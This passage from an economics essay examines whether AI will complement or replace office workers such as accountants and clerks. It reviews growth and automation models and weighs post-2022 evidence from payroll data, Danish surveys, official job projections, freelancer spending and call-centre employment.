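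Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, mention entering data into a spreadsheet as a task that didn't always exist, but their model treats such tasks as new procedures for old ones. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti chose this approach because it was simpler and because adding a task can reduce output in a model where every task is necessary.

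Asking what-if questions can be classed as a new task or as a better way of doing an old one. It was new work for accountants, but it often replaced guessing in the old task of deciding what to do. A forecaster who counts on new tasks should therefore be able to name one and explain why a person would do it.

### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard reply to the fear that AI will leave people with nothing to do is that computing time is limited. Even if AI is better at every task, people should do the tasks where they are least far behind it, which frees computers for the rest.

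Suppose an hour of computing produces 20 forecasts or 200 letters, while a person produces one forecast or two letters in an hour. Each forecast the person makes saves three minutes of computing, which is enough for ten letters. She is therefore more useful making forecasts than writing letters, even though AI is far faster at both. But if an hour of computing costs $20, the three minutes she saves are worth $1, so no employer has a reason to pay her more than $1 an hour. Comparative advantage means she can still do useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

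People won't necessarily have an occupation to themselves either. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. (Restrepo sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.) If AI wrote only letters and people made all the forecasts, the number of letters would grow with computing power, while the number of forecasts would stay roughly fixed. If the economy needed both, AI would soon be used for forecasts too. AI would be like a country in textbook trade theory that is much larger than its trading partner, and so can make both goods and set their relative price.

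Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, condenses Restrepo's argument into two formulas. With a single kind of worker, they are:

Before full automation: Y = Q^(1 − α) × L^α

After full automation: Y = A × (Q + κL)

Y is output, Q is computing, L is labour, and α is the share of tasks that need people. A is the output from one unit of computing, and κ is the amount of computing needed to do one worker's job. In the first formula, labour and computing multiply, so more computing makes each worker more valuable. In the second they add, so each worker contributes A × κ however much computing there is. Restrepo's title comes from this change. If half of us stopped working, today's economy would collapse, but the economy described by the second formula would barely shrink.

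More reassuringly, he also proves that total wages under full automation would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as people used to, and earn their old wages there.

This guarantee covers only workers' total earnings, so accountants could lose while nurses gained. It compares those earnings with what workers would earn in an economy without computing, so it doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages. In the example with 900 machine-hours, the workers' earnings fall from 100 to 50 when the last task becomes automatable, and the guarantee still holds because they earned 50 before the machines arrived. A zone without AI would also have to compete with everyone outside it for land and energy. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails in that case, though he expects AI to increase the supply of such resources.

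### Scarce computing power

In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero under full automation because computing always has other uses. An employer will hire a person as long as she costs less than the computing that would replace her. This protects wages less as that computing gets cheaper. If AI can make a cash forecast for $5, an analyst who takes ten hours to make the same forecast by hand can't charge more than 50 cents an hour.

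Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all existing computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Computing looks extremely scarce by that measure, but making a cash forecast doesn't require imitating a whole brain, and competition ties pay to the cheapest method that works. Restrepo also cites estimates that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make all human work a negligible part of the total.

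Scarce computing could still make the change gentler. Restrepo finds that when computing is the constraint, wages move gradually as it becomes worthwhile to automate one task after another. When the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, a worker's pay drops suddenly once somebody works out how to automate the last task. Until then, employers pay extra for her because they have no other way to get the work done.

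Office work seems closer to the sudden version. Running an AI agent is already cheap compared with an analyst's time, and employers keep the analyst mainly because the agent's results aren't reliable enough to use unchecked.

### Buyers who want a person

Some customers may prefer a person even when a machine does the work just as well. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that we may choose to value experiences that involve people, such as music and sport. Restrepo doubts that this preference is absolute. He asks whether someone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. In his model, enough extra computing can therefore make up for the lack of a human touch.

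That may be right for therapy, where the patient wants to get better, but it is less convincing for a marathon or a christening. People come to those largely for the person taking part, so a necessary task needs a person by definition. This argument applies to little office work, though. Managers reading a cash forecast don't usually care who chose the assumptions, unless they want to hold someone responsible for them.

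Even a strong preference for human workers may not support high pay for everyone who needs a job. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality, design and customer support as possible examples. People might keep these jobs under full automation, but he finds that their pay would stay below the cost of automating them, because so many workers would be available that it wouldn't be worth using computing power for this work. If buyers refused machines at any price, that cost would be infinite and would no longer limit pay, but competition from accountants and clerks looking for new jobs still could.

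### How long bottlenecks last

The last reply is that full automation would change everything but is a long way off. Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest of the economy. They calculate that if software became infinitely abundant today, Americans would be only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of the economy and everything else would still be scarce. Autor gives the formula, in which infinite output of something with a share s of total costs multiplies production by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily other things can replace it. The 2% assumes that σ is 0.5. At 0.8 the gain would be about 8%, so the result depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

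Jones and Tonetti use the history of American automation since 1950 to simulate future growth. If AI follows past patterns, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes grow explosively, but not until around 2060. In both cases, large gains come only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

These dates are rough. Jones and Tonetti's paper is a draft, and they warn that its numbers may change. They estimated which tasks machines had taken over each year by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". The past may also not include the relevant kind of automation, since no earlier machine could attempt most office tasks.

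In a February 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti presented a baseline simulation that falls between Growiec's two extremes. In it, the set of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never disappears, and capital's share of income stays at around a third, which leaves workers with roughly two-thirds. People can therefore earn most of the economy's income from a tiny set of tasks, provided the economy can't do without those tasks.

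Whether some tasks will always need people may depend on how complex work can get. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume that machines handle increasingly complex tasks over time. Wages may rise forever if enough tasks always remain beyond the machines' reach, which requires the distribution of task complexity to have a thick tail. Suppose the share of tasks more complex than level c is 1 ÷ c. Machines that reach level 10 leave people 10% of tasks, and machines that reach level 100 still leave them 1%. If the distribution has a thin tail, such as when the share is e^(−c), people would have less than 0.01% of tasks left by level 10.

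The thick tail has to consist of tasks that people can do and machines can't. Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task a person can. If anyone builds it, no such tasks remain, however complicated work becomes. Their optimistic case is therefore a reason to doubt that full automation will arrive, but it doesn't show that wages would be safe if it did.

Farboodi and colleagues reach a less optimistic conclusion about a slow transition. In the version of their model with a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do declines ever more slowly. With invented numbers, it might be 50% after ten years, 25% after twenty and 12.5% after forty. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because the computing would cost too much. But if tasks depend strongly on each other, wages rise at first and then stagnate.

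A bottleneck also helps workers only if it is human work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, predicts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030 but will mostly be things like energy. The date is a guess, and the post relies on optimism about how fast robots will become dexterous. But the distinction between human work and other bottlenecks is sound, because if electricity is the bottleneck, the extra income goes mainly to people who own power stations.

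Jones and Tonetti's long timetable covers the whole economy, and a particular occupation could lose its last human task decades earlier. Jones contrasts radiologists, whose pay can rise when AI takes over three-quarters of their tasks, with Uber drivers, whose pay he expects to fall because AI can do their whole job. If nobody needs the analyst to check cash forecasts, bottlenecks elsewhere will raise her pay only if she can do the work that remains scarce. Growiec assumes in his model that every worker can do every task, but he acknowledges that in reality some people may be unable to do the remaining tasks at any wage.

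## Checking the prediction against jobs and pay since 2022

A forecaster can also check her prediction against changes in jobs and pay since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. She should decide beforehand which changes would support each hypothesis, because it is easy to explain almost any figure afterwards. If accountants' average pay rises, for example, AI may have made accountants more valuable, or firms may have stopped hiring beginners, who earn less.

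### What each hypothesis predicts

| | AI complements the occupation | AI substitutes for it | AI has had little effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, compared with less exposed occupations | Grows faster | Grows more slowly or falls | About the same |
| Pay for the same worker | Rises faster | Rises more slowly or falls | About the same |
| Hiring of beginners | Keeps up with other hiring | Falls first | About the same |
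| Output per worker | Rises | Rises | About the same |

Output per worker should rise whether AI complements workers or replaces some of them, so productivity figures don't show which is happening. Employment and pay are more useful, especially together. If knowledge workers' jobs and pay kept up with those in other occupations while employers used AI heavily, that would be evidence against replacement. If both fell behind, that would be evidence against complementing, unless customers were buying less for some unrelated reason.

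The prediction about beginners depends on a guess that employers will leave vacancies unfilled rather than dismiss people, because it is easier. Beginners also often do routine work that a senior colleague can check, which is the easiest kind to give to AI. So AI could replace beginners in an occupation while complementing their managers.

A finding of no change, which people often quote as good news for workers, is also what we would expect if employers had barely begun to give AI whole tasks.

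### Accountants who use AI

Accountants who use AI seem to get much more done. Researchers surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a company that sells AI accounting software to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. They moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers were 12% more detailed. Experienced accountants intervened more when the software indicated low confidence.

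Some of the 55% increase in clients may be because the busiest accountants were the keenest to try AI. In a 40-hour week, 8.5% of the time is 3.4 hours, which wouldn't make room for that many more clients unless data entry had taken up most of the week or AI had sped up the other work too.

Even if the result is accurate, it doesn't show whether AI complements accountants. If each accountant can serve 55% more clients and the number of clients stays the same, firms need 35% fewer accountants (1 − 1 ÷ 1.55). But a firm that has been turning clients away might keep all its accountants.

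UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes a study of more than 76 million job postings from about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023. For each specialist a company hired to combine AI skills with accounting, it posted about five fewer jobs that required accounting skills, and about two fewer for traditional roles such as auditor or tax specialist. Companies that used more AI in accounting filed their annual reports about five days sooner. Their audits cost roughly $425,000 less, with no meaningful change in how often they had to correct published accounts.

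The cheaper audits are bad for auditors because companies won't order more of them. As an illustration rather than a result, John Gallemore, one of the researchers, suggests that a firm that once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants might now need two to oversee the process. Job postings are also an imperfect measure of jobs, and a company reorganising its finance department might hire AI specialists and cut accounting posts as part of the same plan.

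This study is evidence against the idea that accountants gain from every new accounting technology. But the AI it covered was mostly machine learning from before ChatGPT, and AI roles made up less than 3% of postings in each area of accounting, so it can't show how much today's AI will affect accountants.

### Official counts and projections

The United States had 1,532,400 jobs for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. The bureau expects 1,446,800 in 2035, a fall of 6%. (It counts jobs, so someone who keeps the books for two businesses counts twice. Comparing this total with household-survey figures, such as Data USA's 1.17 million, would be a mistake.)

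The bureau's projections from a year earlier, listed in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, show the 5% growth that Garicano cited for accountants and auditors, from 1,579,800 jobs in 2024 to 1,652,600 in 2034. That gain of 72,800 jobs is smaller than the expected loss of 85,600 clerk jobs. Accountants' median pay rose 2.4%, from $81,680 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, to $83,680 in 2025. This was roughly the same as inflation, so it gives little support to either hypothesis.

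Citing these projections as evidence that AI will change accounting slowly would be circular, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics starts by assuming that technology will advance at its historical pace. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau states this assumption and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. The bureau also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections couldn't show mass unemployment even if it were coming. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau says the assumption about technology has worked well in the past, partly because employers take time to fit new technology into their business.

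Even with these assumptions, the bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other major group. AI is only one of the reasons. TechInformed points out that the bureau expects the number of switchboard operators to fall 26% because companies use automated phone systems, which are much older than ChatGPT.

Counts of existing jobs are better evidence than projections. The bureau had flagged 18 occupations as exposed to AI, covering about 10 million jobs. Employment in those occupations fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs in that year, or 4.8%, and secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices lost 31,030, or 1.8%. Credit authorisers, checkers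 and clerks had lost 26.2% of their jobs since May 2022.

Much professional work grew over the same period, although researchers had rated it at least as exposed to AI as clerical work. The economist Gad Levanon found that on one of the two best-known exposure indexes, occupations with higher scores tended to grow slightly faster (a correlation of 0.28). This supports Evans's doubts about exposure scores and fits Garicano's theory that clerks' jobs are easier to split up than professionals'. But clerical employment was already shrinking before people began using chatbots, so the decline isn't all due to AI.

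The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes its own categories of occupations' exposure to AI. They combine five outside measures, three of which reflect what AI could do no later than mid-2023, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The bureau cautions that the categories don't distinguish between automating work and helping workers, and that they treat an occupation's tasks as independent of each other. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the highest category, but the bureau expects employment to fall 5% for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4% for web developers.

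### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence about beginners comes from the payroll company ADP. In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. The study's headline figure of 19% is this gap, so it is larger than the actual fall of about 11%. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

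Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample. These figures are evidence against the claim that AI had already replaced office workers in large numbers by mid-2026.

The gap among young workers came about because employers hired fewer of them into exposed occupations. Those already in these occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than others their age.

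Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on Claude conversations to separate occupations where Claude mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. Young people's employment fell where Claude did the tasks, and a one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10%. There was no such decline where Claude mostly helped, and employment of people over 40 rose slightly. This evidence comes closest to distinguishing substitutes from complements, but later releases of the data show a less consistent pattern where Claude helps. Claude also classified the conversations itself, and the two kinds of occupation differ in many other ways.

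Pay changed much less than employment. Among people of all ages who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young people had no clear relationship with exposure, so the beginners firms still hired hadn't become noticeably more valuable or cheaper, at least in base pay. ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. Employers may also be slow to change pay.

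### Interest rates, over-hiring and the pandemic

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring of beginners even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed the gap, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly, so over-hiring in technology can't explain most of it.

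The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations. It uses firms that ADP's data have covered since 2018.

| Difference allowed for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
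| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Allowing for education makes by far the most difference. With all three allowances, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. One explanation is that the pandemic disrupted young people's education, so employers found new graduates less useful. Another is that AI is best at what people can learn from textbooks, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. But a similar gap opened in jobs that mostly don't require a degree, so less useful graduates can't be the whole explanation.

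Young people's employment in exposed occupations was also changing before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose about 13 percentage points by mid-2020, then fell about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took it below its 2018–2019 level. The fall continued for more than three years, although it should have stopped in late 2022 if the boom were the only cause.

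A more general slowdown is harder to rule out. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that sectors with many office jobs, including finance and professional services, had a net loss of jobs over three years despite solid economic growth, and that the losses began long before recent advances in AI. When employers hire and lay off fewer people, those looking for a first job suffer most.

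The most serious doubt is whether the gap is as large outside ADP's sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, and the margin of error included zero. ADP's data showed a gap of 13.2 points over a comparable period. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They also acknowledge that estimates adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the researchers' choices.

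Hiring of beginners in jobs exposed to AI has probably weakened, but by less than 19% nationally, and nobody knows how much of the decline is due to AI. The paper calls its findings descriptive and doesn't claim that AI caused the gap.

### Employers that adopted AI and employers that didn't

If AI is the cause, beginners should lose out most at employers that use it. To check this in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

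By December 2024, adopting chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours in Denmark, even for people who used them every day. The data were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The number of beginners in occupations exposed to AI fell there, as in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged employees to use AI.

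People's work did change. At workplaces with active AI programmes, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output, compared with about 8% elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', though they were too few to affect the average. This somewhat supports the view that AI will complement workers, but ambitious people may have been more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job.

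The Danish result is good evidence that adopting chatbots did not by itself lead employers to cut beginners' jobs in 2023 and 2024. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect on the whole market. Suppose one accounting firm adopts AI and takes clients from a rival that hasn't, and the rival stops recruiting. AI would then have reduced the number of beginners who find work, but the loss would appear at the firm that doesn't use it. Employers might also stop recruiting because they expect AI to do the work later.

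By contrast, Raymond and Dillon found that American companies cut technical hiring by 29% after adopting GitHub Copilot. Programming was one of the first kinds of work that AI did well, so both results could be right for the occupations and years they cover.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used spending records from his employer, the expense-management company Ramp, to study firms that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms had stopped using the marketplaces by mid-2025.

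Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, AI spending rose by about three cents for every dollar that spending on the marketplaces fell. Stevens interprets this as AI replacing labour at a small fraction of the cost. (His estimates of the two changes, a rise of 0.8 percentage points in AI's share of spending and a fall of 15 in the marketplaces' share, imply about five cents.) In the next group, AI spending rose by 30 cents for each dollar, so the ratio is very uncertain.

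It is also unclear how much of the freelancers' work AI took over. Companies often hire freelancers for a single project, so many that bought freelance work in early 2022 would have stopped by 2025 even without AI, and the heaviest buyers had the most spending to cut. Some companies may have hired employees instead. Stevens notes that the heaviest buyers' spending on the marketplaces was already changing before ChatGPT, and that his results don't show what happened to employment overall. Still, his findings are consistent with the drop in Upwork postings for writing that Chin and colleagues found.

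### Call centres

Customer service has some of the clearest signs of replacement. Global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Employment had fallen from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, but in none of the previous 62 quarters, going back to 2009.

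The timing alone would be weak evidence, but Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT, but afterwards call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. Only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

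The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure includes many kinds of office work besides call centres. Work may also be moving there from richer countries, where Revelio found that the decline began. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI may reduce language barriers and so make it easier to trade labour between countries. If so, AI could complement workers in the Philippines while replacing better-paid workers in richer countries.

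A fall of 5.3% in under three years is modest for an occupation that many people expected AI to eliminate quickly. But it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that when office work gets cheaper, demand for it grows enough to keep the same people employed.

### Errors of timing

ADP's data end three years and seven months after ChatGPT's release. The same interval after VisiCalc first shipped ends in May 1983, when Lotus 1-2-3 had been on sale for only a few months and Excel didn't exist. Nobody could have used job counts from that month to predict what spreadsheets would do to bookkeepers. A forecaster studying tellers in 2000 would have had three decades of evidence on cash machines and would still have missed the fall in teller jobs that began around 2010.

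Office workers have taken up chatbots much faster than they took up spreadsheets, so AI's effects may arrive sooner. But using a chatbot to draft an email is a much smaller change than reorganising a department around AI. In Denmark, use became widespread before earnings or hours changed.

Averages can hide an effect on beginners for years. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the workers in ADP's sample, so a 19% shortfall in their jobs would reduce total employment by less than 2%. Layoff figures would miss the effect too. The bureau expects about 144,100 openings a year for bookkeeping clerks, all of them to replace people who leave. If employers filled only half of these, about 72,000 more jobs would disappear in one year without any layoffs, which is most of the loss the bureau expects over the decade.

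The AI in these studies is also out of date. The data on accounting postings end in 2023, the Danish records in December 2024, the official counts of exposed occupations in May 2025 and Ramp's spending data in September 2025. Even ADP's data end three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Most of the evidence therefore concerns assistants that answered questions or drafted text. It may be a poor guide to agents that can finish some freelance projects without help, though they failed most projects in the 2026 tests.

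A null result from 2024 shouldn't reassure an analyst whose employer has just asked an AI agent for a finished cash forecast. But a weak correlation from 2025 still doesn't prove that AI has begun to replace people, even though the technology is newer.

### Measurements that would separate the hypotheses

It would be especially informative to see whether the gap spreads to older workers. Among 26- to 30-year-olds in the firms ADP's data cover since 2021, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 7.4 points behind the least exposed fifth by June 2026. In the sample that goes back to 2018, the gap was only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. If AI is beginning to replace knowledge workers, this gap should widen and then reach people in their thirties. If AI mainly complements experienced workers, the gap should stay among beginners, and it may narrow once firms realise they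 need to train future senior staff. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by experience and exposure using ADP data.

Researchers also need to know how much customers buy. For the cash forecast, they would record the number sold, the price, the hours spent on each one and who does the work. If the hours per forecast fell from 10 to 3.5 and sales doubled, the analyst's output per hour would nearly triple, but her total work would fall by 30%. This would look like a success for her if researchers measured only productivity. They also couldn't tell from job counts alone whether AI or weak demand was to blame.

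Studies of employers should measure what AI does as well as whether a firm has bought it. A useful survey would ask how many finished pieces of work went out without a person checking them, and how many hours people spent on review. It would also cover firms without AI in the same market, to see whether they are losing clients. Repeating the survey after each major AI release would show whether entry-level jobs disappear when agents become more reliable. To detect changes in pay, it should follow the same people over time and include their bonuses.

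If AI is slowly complementing workers, sales should eventually grow enough to keep total human hours from falling, and pay should rise for people who use AI well. In the early stages of replacement, more work would go unchecked while total human hours fell, first among beginners and later among the people who used to review their work.
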